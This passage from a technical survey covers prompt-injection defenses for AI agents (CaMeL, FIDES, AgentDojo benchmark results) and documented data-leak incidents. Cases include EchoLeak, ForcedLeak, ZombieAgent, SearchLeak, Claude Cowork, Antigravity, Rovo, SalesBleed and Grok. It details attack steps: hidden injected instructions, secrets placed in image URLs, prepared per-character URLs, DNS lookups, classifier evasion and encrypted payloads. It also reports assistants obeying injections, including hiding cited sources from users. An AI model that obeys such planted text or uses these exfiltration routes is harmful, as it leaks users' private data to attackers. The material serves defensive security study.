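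The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before the system reads any other data. Here, the program reads the channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's address, and sends the message to that address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it passes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels to a policy, which allows or refuses the call.

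An attacker who posts an instruction in the channel cannot add a step to the program, because the planner finished writing it before the channel was read. This protects the control flow, meaning which tools run and in what order. The attacker can still post a false address for Bob and have the program deliver the message there. Only the labels can prevent this attack on the data flow. They mark the address as coming from an untrusted channel, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would refuse the call.

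*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms with a machine-checked example that separating the two models is not enough without labels. The quarantined model follows an injected instruction and copies private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends as intended. Every tool call is expected, so a monitor can stop the leak only if it tracks where the text came from.

### FIDES: planning one step at a time

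The planner in FIDES, the system from Costa and colleagues, chooses each tool call after receiving the previous result, so it doesn't need a complete plan in advance. The software hides a result in a variable only when showing it would make the context window's label stricter, so the planner still sees trusted data directly. The planner can also open a variable, but then the window takes on the variable's label and the policy may block later actions.

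This flexibility matters when the next step depends on what an email contains. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. FIDES can handle this in five steps:

1. The planner has a tool read the emails, and the software hides them in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and the software forces the answer to be true or false.
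3. The planner opens that answer.
4. If it is true, the planner asks the quarantined model for the date, time and participants, which go into a new variable.
5. The planner creates the event from that variable without reading it.

An attacker can falsify the answer in step 2, but can pass only one bit to the planner, which is too little to carry an instruction. FIDES therefore includes the type of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept a true-or-false answer from an untrusted source while rejecting free text. The attacker can still put a fake event in the calendar, because the event's details come from the email.

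CaMeL and FIDES fit neither family of defenses. Unlike input-side defenses, they assume the quarantined model will sometimes follow an injected instruction. Their confidentiality rule controls egress without inspecting the payload, but their integrity rule also covers harm inside the system. It can block a password change prompted by an attacker's email, even if no private data would leave.

### Results on AgentDojo

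Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, the usual test for these systems. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency, and its first version has 97 user tasks. Pairing these with attackers' goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address, gives 629 attack cases. To see whether the user or the attacker succeeded, Debenedetti and colleagues used ordinary code to check the final state of the simulated accounts, because an injection might also fool a language model acting as judge.

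In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks, FIDES without its policy checks carried out 21, and FIDES with the checks carried out none. These figures reflect a manual review. AgentDojo's own code counted three successes against the full system, but the reviewers excluded cases that the policy allowed or that the code had scored incorrectly. Zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though some attacks could still alter text.

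The labels also favored the defense, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. That is a reasonable way to test whether the mechanism works, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it labels a field as trusted that an attacker can write to, the guarantee no longer holds.

Benign utility fell substantially with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack, with an unweighted mean across the four environments.

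| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Hiding data in variables was clearly better than only labeling the context window, but FIDES still completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Most of that loss, about 24 points, appeared before any policy blocked an action, because GPT-4o often mixed up variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, this part shrank to about 6 points. Better models should therefore reduce much of the loss, but not the part caused by the policy. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a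 file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule is meant to prevent.

CaMeL's results show a similar trade-off. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defense, ran CaMeL's published code on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when not under attack. SecureClaw completed 59 and let four attacks through. CaMeL needed an adapter for this comparison, so its developers might get better results.

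Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defenses in *AutoDojo*, which revises its injections according to whether earlier ones worked. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced utility the most on four of five models. If the policy is correct, rewording an injection does not help it pass CaMeL's checks, because those checks do not depend on the wording.

False data is a more serious test than a reworded instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that 23.1% of false-data attacks succeeded against CaMeL in its normal mode and none in its strict mode. Strict mode also tracks implicit flows, where untrusted data influences an action without supplying any of its arguments. For example, a program might pay a known supplier only if an email says the goods have arrived. The supplier's name and the amount are trusted, but whoever wrote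 the email decides whether the payment happens. Strict mode marks the payment as tainted and blocks it, which is safer but also stops the payment when the email is honest.

### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

AgentDojo may make planning in advance look easier than it is. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six of its 97 tasks as needing a plan that changes along the way. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, *AgentDyn*, need one, for example because a website requires the agent to log in before it can continue. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, while an undefended agent with GPT-4o completed 53%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but that is little evidence of a useful defense when the agent completes no tasks.

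Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones where the right actions or answer depend on what the agent reads. The two counts differ partly because a planner can sometimes foresee the possibilities and write a branch for each.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner writes the whole program before seeing the screen, including what to do if a cookie notice appears or a click fails. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. Given five attempts at each task, the system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but on the same set of tasks it succeeded on the first attempt only 28% of the time.

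An attacker could not add steps to these programs but could influence which branch they took. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it as part of its normal routine, which took it to the attacker's site. The researchers had left out CaMeL's data policies, which are hard to apply here because a click at a given point on the screen can do anything. Having two models check each other's view of the page did not reliably solve the problem.

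Token use also depends on the design. In the same study, the version based on CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the full history at every step. Wang and colleagues tested eight defenses of various kinds and found that none combined trustworthiness, high utility and low delay.

### Later versions and the role of the user

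Several 2026 systems try to reduce these drawbacks. ROPE, whose lead author also led the AutoDojo study, accepts a sensitive argument only if it can trace the value to the user. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, ROPE lowered benign utility by at most 7 percentage points, and attacks succeeded in no more than 11% of cases in any category of task. CaMeL loses much more utility but has a near-zero attack success rate.

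CaMeLoT checks CaMeL's program before it runs. It translates the program into a model of every path it could take and checks those paths against rules, such as one forbidding a payment if untrusted data determined the recipient or the amount. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and can rewrite the program. This avoids stopping a task partway through, but Nikolaou and colleagues note that their simplified treatment of loops may block some safe plans.

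Agents that write and run arbitrary code are a harder case. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES offers a sound guarantee for them, and that building the two-model split into the architecture is too rigid.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that an undefended agent that acts freely is the wrong baseline for measuring how much a defense reduces usefulness, because many commercial agents already ask the user to approve consequential actions. An agent with labels needs approval only when an action would break the policy. Their system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the planner what the labels and policies are, so that it can avoid refusals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking the user anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary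 agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a list of ten errands, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Fewer questions should make people less likely to approve without reading, but each answer matters more. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a user will review and stop actions that come from an injection. If the user endorses the email without noticing an eleventh errand added by an attacker, the software treats the attacker's text as trusted.

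## Documented leaks through images and links

Researchers have tested label-tracking systems such as CaMeL and FIDES mainly on benchmarks. The commercial assistants in the best-known leaks had simpler defenses, such as a list of servers that replies could load images from. Since 2023, outside researchers have repeatedly found ways to get private data out of these assistants using only an image or a link.

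### Why a displayed image can leak data

Many assistants format their replies in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks for headings, links and images. To show an image, the model writes a caption and the image's web address. The chat program turns this into an image on the page, and the browser contacts the address to download it. As Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* explains, the browser does this without the user having to click anything.

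If an injected instruction has made the model add private data to an image's address, the request for that image sends the data to the attacker. The attacker's server doesn't need to return a picture, so the most the user might notice is a broken image.

An assistant can leak data through images and links even if it has no tool for sending messages. The model only writes text, so a check on tool calls won't detect the leak.

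### Content Security Policy

Browsers could already block such requests using a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules that a website sends with a page to specify which servers the page may contact. Images, scripts, fonts and other resources have separate rules. A rule can name a single file, a whole server or, with a wildcard, every subdomain of a domain. If a reply contains an image from an unlisted server, the browser doesn't send the request.

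A Content Security Policy (CSP) is an allow-list that checks where a request goes but not what data it carries, and the browser enforces it independently of the model. An injected instruction can make the model write any address, but it cannot add a server to the list.

Web developers mostly use CSP against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a malicious script to run on someone else's page. CSP limits the damage when other checks have failed. According to *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2021), a draft from the web standards consortium W3C, it is "not intended as a first line of defense" against such attacks.

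*Content Security Policy Level 3*, the W3C's current draft, explains that a policy can reduce exfiltration by listing the servers a page may contact, but the protection is only as good as the least restrictive rule. A page that may load only images, but from any server, can still leak data to anyone. A policy that restricts only images, scripts and fonts leaves other kinds of request open unless it includes a default rule.

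The browser checks only the requests it makes itself, so it cannot detect whether a listed server passes the data on to another server. CSP also doesn't restrict which links a user may click. The 2021 draft had a rule for where a page could send its visitors, but the current draft no longer lists it.

### Bing Chat, 2023: no egress check

In 2023, Embrace The Red found that Microsoft's Bing Chat would display an image from the researcher's own server. The researcher put instructions in the text of a web page, as an attacker could do through a comment or an advertisement. When a user chatted with Bing about the page, the model followed the instructions. It waited two turns, then wrote an image whose address contained an encoded summary of the page and the chat, along with a secret from the page. The researcher mentions no filter on the page's text that interfered.

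Embrace The Red reported the problem on April 8 and heard on June 15 that Microsoft had fixed it. The old attacks no longer worked, at least partly because Microsoft had added a Content Security Policy that allowed images from only four Bing servers. Bing Chat also seemed to have blocked the researcher's test domain, but that is a much weaker measure because an attacker can register another one.

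The CSP did not make the model any harder to fool, but the browser would no longer deliver the data to an unlisted server.

### EchoLeak, 2025: three checks in one chain

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, now part of the security company Cato Networks, reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams chats. It had both input filters and egress controls, but a single email got past all of them. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

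The attacker only had to send an email, but the attack depended on Copilot's search retrieving that email when the employee asked about something else. The team wrote a long message that repeated the instructions under headings for many common workplace topics, so some part of it was likely to match whatever the employee asked.

Microsoft had a classifier meant to stop injections before they reached the model. The team got past it by writing the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioning AI. A colleague could plausibly have sent such an email, so the classifier again lacked the context needed to recognize the attack. Ravia considers these emails inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that good training examples of real injections are scarce.

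The model was now following the attacker's instructions, but the data could not get out because Copilot removed links to outside websites from its replies. Microsoft's filter recognized only the usual Markdown form, in which the address comes right after the link's text. Markdown also allows a label there, with the address given elsewhere in the reply, and the team used this form to get a working link onto the screen. The employee still had to click the link to send the data.

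The filter had the same gap for images, which browsers load without a click. But Copilot's CSP stopped the browser from loading an image from the attacker's server. Ravia published the list of permitted image sources, which has 29 distinct entries, mostly for Microsoft services, including 11 wildcards. The team searched these services for one that would fetch any address it was given.

The researchers found the first route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for hosting company sites and files. It used a SharePoint site set up by the attacker, but the employee first had to accept an invitation to that site. They then found a route through Teams that required no invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the content security policy (CSP) allowed, and Teams requested the attacker's address with the secret in it.

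Copilot normally names the emails it has used, which might have warned the employee. The team's email told Copilot not to name them, and it didn't. An instruction was enough to defeat this safeguard because it relied on the model to name the emails. The link filter and the CSP did not rely on the model, so the team had to find a separate flaw in each.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) date Microsoft's full fix to May 2025 and report no evidence that real attackers had used the flaw. They describe a change that strips embedded images and the second kind of link from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These changes make the attack harder to start, but they don't fix the wider problem of trusted services that fetch addresses for anyone. The wildcard for Bing was already on the list in 2025 and was still allowed a year later,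 when other researchers used it.

### ForcedLeak, 2025: a trusted domain for sale

EchoLeak needed a trusted service that would pass data on, but in ForcedLeak, researchers at Noma Security could buy the trusted domain. They found the flaw in Agentforce, which runs agents on a company's Salesforce customer records. Many companies have a Salesforce form on their website where anyone can submit an inquiry, which becomes a sales lead in those records. Noma put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent about that lead, the agent also looked up leads' email addresses and put them in an image URL.

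Input defenses did little to stop the injection. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Noma blamed weak context validation and overly permissive model behavior. The injected text was also written to look like a standard business request.

Salesforce had an egress control, a Content Security Policy (CSP) that blocked images from untrusted servers. But Willison explains that it still allowed every subdomain of a domain that had expired. Registering the domain again cost about five dollars, according to an O'Reilly article. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reported that Noma said exfiltration "would have been impossible" without this gap.

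The browser applied the policy correctly, but the policy still allowed a domain that Salesforce no longer owned. An allow-list needs maintenance even if the product doesn't change, because domains expire and companies sell them.

Salesforce regained the domain and corrected the policy. It also added a second allow-list, Trusted URLs, which stops its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Noma reported the flaw on July 28, and Salesforce began enforcing the new list on September 8, according to the timeline in Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. The second list adds the most protection if Salesforce maintains it separately, because copying entries between the lists would also copy any mistakes.

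Salesforce's *Security Advisories* describe another measure against injections, in which agents ask for confirmation before standard actions. This helps with actions like password resets, but it probably would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the employee had asked for an answer and displaying it was enough to send the data.

The O'Reilly article uses ForcedLeak to argue that companies put too much effort into filtering inputs and should have ordinary, deterministic software check each action. The case supports only part of this argument, because although the input defenses failed, Salesforce already had a deterministic check on where images could come from, and that check allowed the leak.

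### ZombieAgent, 2026: one address per character

An address check can also fail when the attacker openly owns the destination and follows the rule. *ShadowLeak* (September 2025), from the security company Radware, describes an attack on ChatGPT when it was connected to Gmail and could browse the web. The data left from OpenAI's own servers, so neither a CSP in the user's browser nor a firewall at the user's company could block the request, which never passed through them.

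Earlier attacks of this kind had the model add private data to a URL supplied by the attacker. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open URLs only exactly as provided, even when instructed to add something. Radware doesn't make clear whether separate software enforced this rule or the model had learned to refuse.

Zvika Babo, the Radware researcher who found the new attack, got around the rule by preparing all the addresses in advance. The malicious email contained one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT found the private data and opened the addresses matching its characters one after another, without changing any of them, so the attacker could read the text from the server's log.

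Requests may arrive out of order, so Radware also prepared a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. A 20-character secret made of letters and digits needs 36 × 20 = 720 addresses, of which the model opens 20. The separate sets also get around a ban on opening the same address twice, which would limit how much a single set of 36 addresses could leak.

The attack began when a user asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail and ChatGPT read the malicious email. An attacker could hide the instructions from the user by writing them in white text or a tiny font, or by putting them in the footer. Radware doesn't describe any input filter that the attack had to bypass. Radware also leaked data through images, but considered that method less reliable and easier to block.

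OpenAI had two other restrictions meant to stop an attack from lasting beyond one conversation. ChatGPT could not use its long-term memory after using a connected service such as Gmail in the same chat, and it could not open attacker-provided addresses stored in memory. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connected service afterward. Radware used a shared file to store in memory an instruction to read a particular email before answering the user. That email contained the addresses, so ChatGPT did not have to take them from memory.

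Radware also used the memory to tamper with a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice. No egress control would have prevented this harm.

Radware reported the attack on September 26, 2025, OpenAI fixed it on December 16, and Radware published its account in January 2026. According to *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, on the news aggregator Particle, ChatGPT now opens links from emails only if they are already publicly known. This is much stricter than the old rule because an attacker can no longer create a set of addresses and use them immediately. It resembles the crawler-based address check that OpenAI later described.

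### SearchLeak, 2026: cleaned too late

In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time in its Enterprise Search (CVE-2026-42824). Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how one click on a link could send email titles, including those with security codes, to an attacker. The same method could reach meeting details and company files.

The link led to Microsoft's real website with the attacker's instructions already in the search field, and Copilot carried them out as soon as the page opened. Unlike an indirect injection through an email or a web page, these instructions reached Copilot as if the user had typed them. Filtering retrieved documents or training the model to distrust them would therefore not have helped. Varonis had used the same technique against the consumer version of Copilot and was surprised that it still worked against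 the business version, which was supposed to have additional guardrails.

The instructions told Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of an image. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned formatting code in the reply into plain text so that the browser would not load anything, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. Because Copilot displays its reply as it writes, the browser loaded the image before the safeguard ran and made the reply look harmless.

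The CSP would still have blocked an image from the attacker's server, so Varonis used Bing, which the policy allowed. Bing's search-by-image feature takes an image's address, and Bing's servers fetch the image. The browser contacted Bing, which then requested the image from the attacker's server at an address containing the email's title.

Bing's main site was also among the four servers from which Bing Chat could still load images after Microsoft's 2023 fix. Nobody reported this route at the time, and the image search may have worked differently then. A server that is safe to load images from today can become a way to leak data when its owner adds a feature, even if the allow-list stays the same.

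Varonis concludes that every step was necessary for the leak. If the cleaning had happened in time, the image would have become plain text, and if Bing had not passed the request on, the CSP would have stopped the leak. Either egress fix would have worked even with Copilot still following the attacker's instructions.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft found no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but it scored 6.5 on the standard ten-point severity scale, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak, because the victim had to click a link. Needing a click may not offer much protection in an office, where people often click links to Microsoft's website.

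### Display paths outside the main application

Even if a developer checks every image in an application, the application can still leak data when another program displays the same text. For example, link previews in chat apps can leak data without a click, because the app contacts the linked website to get a title and thumbnail. According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, this is the same type of request as a click.

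Chat apps introduced link previews for messages between people, who rarely put someone else's password in a link. The feature became risky when developers connected agents to these apps. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular agent that people can message through Telegram, was vulnerable to leaks through link previews in its default configuration. A content security policy (CSP) on the developer's website would not prevent such a leak, because the chat app makes the request.

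OpenClaw users can turn off Telegram's link previews with one setting. This stops previews from leaking data, but the injection and the link remain, so a user who clicks the link will still leak the data. PromptArmor argues that chat apps should let developers control previews for individual chats or channels, and that agent developers should use that control. For now, each side can easily assume that the other has dealt with the problem.

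In another case, a successful check helped cause the leak. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a test application for bank staff verifying customers' identities. The application gave a model the customer's private details along with web content, some of which contained an injection. The model included an image in its reply, with the private details in the image's address. A second language model reviewed the reply and blocked it, so the image never appeared in the application.

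The application then flagged the conversation for review. When a developer opened it in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer displayed the blocked reply with its formatting, including the image. The developer's browser loaded the image and sent the customer's details to the attacker. The output filter had stopped the application from displaying the reply, but the reply was still in the log.

PromptArmor points out that the same leak could happen even if the application used a CSP, removed images from replies or displayed only plain text. Removing an image can leave a strange or empty reply. A user may mark that reply as bad, which can lead a developer to open the log. PromptArmor found the same weakness in several of OpenAI's preview and testing tools, where developers are likely to look at unusual replies.

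PromptArmor submitted its report in November 2025, but the company that screens such reports for OpenAI closed it as not applicable in December. OpenAI saw the problem only after PromptArmor published it. In January 2026, OpenAI reopened the report and said a fix was under way. The application's developers could do little about the viewer except avoid opening suspicious logs in it.

### How the egress checks failed

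The cases fall into a few types of failure. EchoLeak and SearchLeak each appear twice because each attack had to defeat two egress checks.

| Type of failure | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| A trusted service passed the data on | Teams in EchoLeak, Bing in SearchLeak |
| A trusted domain became available to outsiders | ForcedLeak |
| A filter missed one way of writing a link | EchoLeak |
| A filter ran after the image had loaded | SearchLeak |
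| A rule allowed addresses prepared by the attacker | ZombieAgent |
| The display path had no check | Bing Chat, link previews, OpenAI's log viewer |

In every case, the model did what the attacker wanted, but this was not enough where a working egress check was in place. Aim Labs also had to find the gap in the link filter and then a service in Teams, Noma an expired domain, and Varonis a timing error and a service in Bing. ZombieAgent comes closest to an exception because the model did the encoding itself, but the attack also depended on a rule that accepted any ready-made address.

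The EchoLeak team got past the input classifier by changing how the email was written, without finding a flaw in the surrounding software. Egress controls have an advantage here because a developer can fix a gap in a link filter and write a test for it, whereas a classifier trained to catch one email may still miss the next. However, Microsoft's experience shows that fixing one gap may leave similar ones open.

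These cases provide little evidence of how often egress checks fail, because researchers usually publish attacks that work. If a CSP blocks an attempt and the researcher gives up, there is normally no report. Most of these accounts also come from security companies, which benefit from making such flaws look serious. In both Copilot cases, Microsoft knew of no real attack.

The number of trusted services is the hardest part to control. Varonis recommends treating any allowed domain that fetches URLs for its users as a possible route for leaking data. Copilot's 2025 list seems harder to check this way than a list of four servers, because it had 11 wildcards, including one for SharePoint, where outsiders can create their own sites. A CSP can name individual files instead, but W3C warns that such detailed lists for scripts tend to be brittle and hard to maintain. If an assistant doesn't need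 to show images from the web, leaving them out of its replies is simpler.

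## Documented leaks through tool calls and trusted services

An assistant that never displays an image can still leak data if it can open web pages, run programs or post messages. The requests that carry the data often come from the agent's own software, as in ShadowLeak, so rules in the user's browser can't block them.

The simplest cases involve no egress check. Willison's *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a test in which the security team of Brave, a competing browser, told the AI browser Fellou to visit a page with planted instructions. Fellou then opened the user's Gmail, read the subject line of the latest email, and opened a URL on another server that contained the subject line. Most of the products below restricted outgoing data in some way, and the leaks show where those restrictions fell short.

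### Claude Cowork: the right server, the wrong account

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for everyday office work. It runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the user's own) that by default can contact only domains on an allowlist. The list is meant to keep injected instructions from sending out the user's data (Willison, 2026). Two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated a leak through a domain on the list.

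In the demonstration, a user gives Cowork a folder of property files and uploads a document from the internet that supposedly teaches Claude how to analyze them. The document contains instructions hidden in tiny white letters. When the user asks for the analysis, Claude follows the hidden instructions and uploads the largest file through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other programs use Claude and store files with Anthropic. The hidden text supplies the attacker's API key, so the file, a loan estimate with partial Social Security numbers, goes to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork never asks the user for approval.

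The allow-list worked as configured, because the data went to a permitted domain. But every Anthropic customer uses that domain, and the list did not distinguish the user's account from the attacker's.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In another test, a developer uploaded a malicious integration guide, and Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, also sent customer records to an attacker's account. One successful attack per model is too few to estimate a failure rate, but using a stronger model was not enough to prevent the leak.

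Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind Embrace The Red, had already found the weakness in a Claude product that predates Cowork. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025. Anthropic had acknowledged the problem but not fixed it. It advised Cowork users not to grant access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions, which Willison considered unfair to ask of people who don't program.

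According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Anthropic responded to PromptArmor's report by updating the virtual machine to restrict file access. This limits what an attacker can steal. To block this exfiltration route, Anthropic would also have to make the virtual machine reject every API key except the user's own.

### Google Antigravity: a public request log on the default list

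Antigravity is Google's code editor with built-in agents, which run on its Gemini models. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, published in November 2025, describes a developer who asks an agent for help with an Oracle payment product and gives it a guide from the web. Halfway through, the guide contains hidden instructions to collect code and credentials and send them to a supposed visualization tool.

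The first obstacle was Antigravity's default block on the agent reading files that the developer has told Git, a version-control program, to ignore. Developers often keep passwords and keys in these files. The block applied to the agent's file-reading tool but not to its terminal, so Gemini printed the file with an ordinary terminal command.

Gemini then put the credentials into a web address and passed the address to a second agent that operates a browser. The browser had an allow-list, but Google's default list included a public software-testing service where anyone can create an address and see all requests sent to it. The attacker only needed to create an address there and read the credentials in its log.

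The remaining safeguard was human review, and the recommended settings let Gemini determine when to trigger it. Antigravity also encourages developers to run several agents in the background, so PromptArmor thought users were very unlikely to watch every action.

Removing the logging service from the allow-list would have stopped this version of the attack. But PromptArmor found three other leaks that did not need the browser, and Willison asked whether a terminal command could have sent the data directly. A browser-only allow-list would not have prevented that. Willison advises giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, which reduces the damage however an attacker gets the data out.

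Google already warned new users about data exfiltration and listed it as a known issue that it was working to fix, so PromptArmor published without reporting the flaw first. Antigravity inherited some of its problems from Windsurf, the editor it is based on. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* notes that Google had not addressed flaws that the researcher reported to Windsurf in May 2025. Odson and Morris described another Antigravity leak in *Faking the Pipeline* (June 2026). They disguised the instructions as an error log with recovery steps, hid them in a web page's title, and combined the agent's terminal access with its ability to display images.

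### Atlassian Rovo: search off, fetching still on

Rovo is an agent that works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, a task tracker, and Confluence, a document store. An administrator can turn off web search for the whole organization, but PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows that this setting did not prevent a leak to the web.

Rovo has one tool for searching and another for opening the results, and the setting removed only the search tool. In PromptArmor's test, a user uploaded a guide to organizing tickets that contained a hidden instruction. Rovo then added text from Jira and Confluence to a URL on the attacker's site and opened that URL without asking for approval. A user who returned to the chat later would have seen suggested ticket updates and no sign of the leak.

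The setting removed one source of untrusted content but left the sink in place. An administrator could reasonably have expected that turning off web search would stop the assistant from contacting any website. The setting also left other sources, since injected instructions can arrive in uploaded files, support tickets and data from connected services.

Rovo's tool for opening URLs had no protection against URLs the agent had composed itself, so a single URL with the data attached was enough to leak it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict such URLs, so researchers had to prepare many in advance to get data out of their products. Rovo also displayed images from the web, which gave attackers a second way to get data out.

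PromptArmor reported the flaws on May 23, 2026. Atlassian opened a case but stopped responding, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published more than two months later. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Atlassian did fix a Rovo leak that began with a crafted link instead of an uploaded file.

### SalesBleed: a gap in the check that replaced the old one

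In September 2026, the security company Zenity disclosed SalesBleed, a way around Trusted URLs, the allow-list that Salesforce had added to Agentforce after ForcedLeak.

As in ForcedLeak, the instructions arrived in a sales lead from a public web form and took effect when an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead. 三村 (2026) notes in the Japanese news report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that the agent in Zenity's tests could read customer accounts as well as leads. A lead submitted by a stranger could therefore influence an agent with access to much more valuable data.

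Trusted URLs, the check meant to remove the attacker's address from the answer, mishandled certain domain endings and special character sequences, according to Antipov (2026) in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, a Russian news report. The attacker could write an address that the check failed to block but the browser still used. EchoLeak exploited a similar mismatch between how a link filter and a display program parsed the same text.

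Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes data leaving through the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Before a browser can contact a server, it must look up the server's name. If an attacker owns a domain, lookups for any name under it normally go to a name server the attacker controls. The attacker therefore receives any secret placed at the front of the name, even if the browser never loads a page or an image. A full name can have up to 253 characters, with at most 63 between dots, so a 20-character key fits easily into one lookup.

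The interfaces of Agentforce and Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, gave users a false impression of control. Agentforce could display a notice that security policies had blocked the content when the data had already left. Antipov compares this with Kiro, where data could reach an attacker before the user clicked the button to allow it.

SalesBleed also worked through Slack, which contacted the attacker's server to build a link preview. According to Willison (2024), an app can turn off previews for the messages it posts, so developers of Slack agents can prevent this.

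A third flaw let Agentforce reply in Slack discussions without asking the user or clearly showing who had started the action. An attacker could use this to send phishing messages to employees from a trusted company agent. A destination check would not have blocked the messages, because the company's own Slack was a legitimate destination.

Zenity reported the flaws on June 1 and confirmed the last fix on September 21. Salesforce corrected Trusted URLs in August and now requires confirmation before the agent posts in Slack. The malicious lead had stayed in the database, so its instructions could work each time someone made a new request about it. After ForcedLeak, The Hacker News had relayed advice to search existing leads for suspicious instructions, which remains useful even after a fix.

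### Grok: instructions a filter could not read

An attacker can encrypt instructions so that an input filter cannot read them. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes such an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant. A web page contained encrypted instructions, the information needed to decrypt them, and a request to do so. When a user asked Grok to summarize the page, Grok decrypted the instructions with its code tool, followed them, and sent the user's chat history to the attacker. The user did not have to click anything and received no warning.

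Attackers had used simpler encodings before. In an August 2025 attack on the coding tool Cursor, Zenity put encoded instructions in a support email, which became a Jira ticket. The model could decode them without running a program. Zenity also described the access key by its appearance instead of calling it a key, because models often refuse requests to steal keys.

A model cannot undo strong encryption just by processing the text. It has to run a program, and Adversa AI argues that this helps the attacker because the decrypted instructions come back as the output of code the model has just run, which it treats as more trustworthy than text from a web page.

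The Grok attack resembles the time-lock puzzles in Ball and colleagues' impossibility proof, but it is a less fundamental problem for filters. The page included everything needed for decryption, so a filter could in principle decrypt the text itself. It could also inspect the code tool's output before the model reads it. In both cases, the filter would have to recognize the decrypted text as an attack. Running code from every web page would also be slow and create risks of its own.

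An egress control can work without decrypting anything. Adversa AI recommends taint tracking, which means labeling data by origin and checking any tool call whose arguments come from fetched or decrypted content. Grok had no such control between the decrypted instructions and a tool that could contact the internet. Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI in June 2026 and could still reproduce it on August 19.

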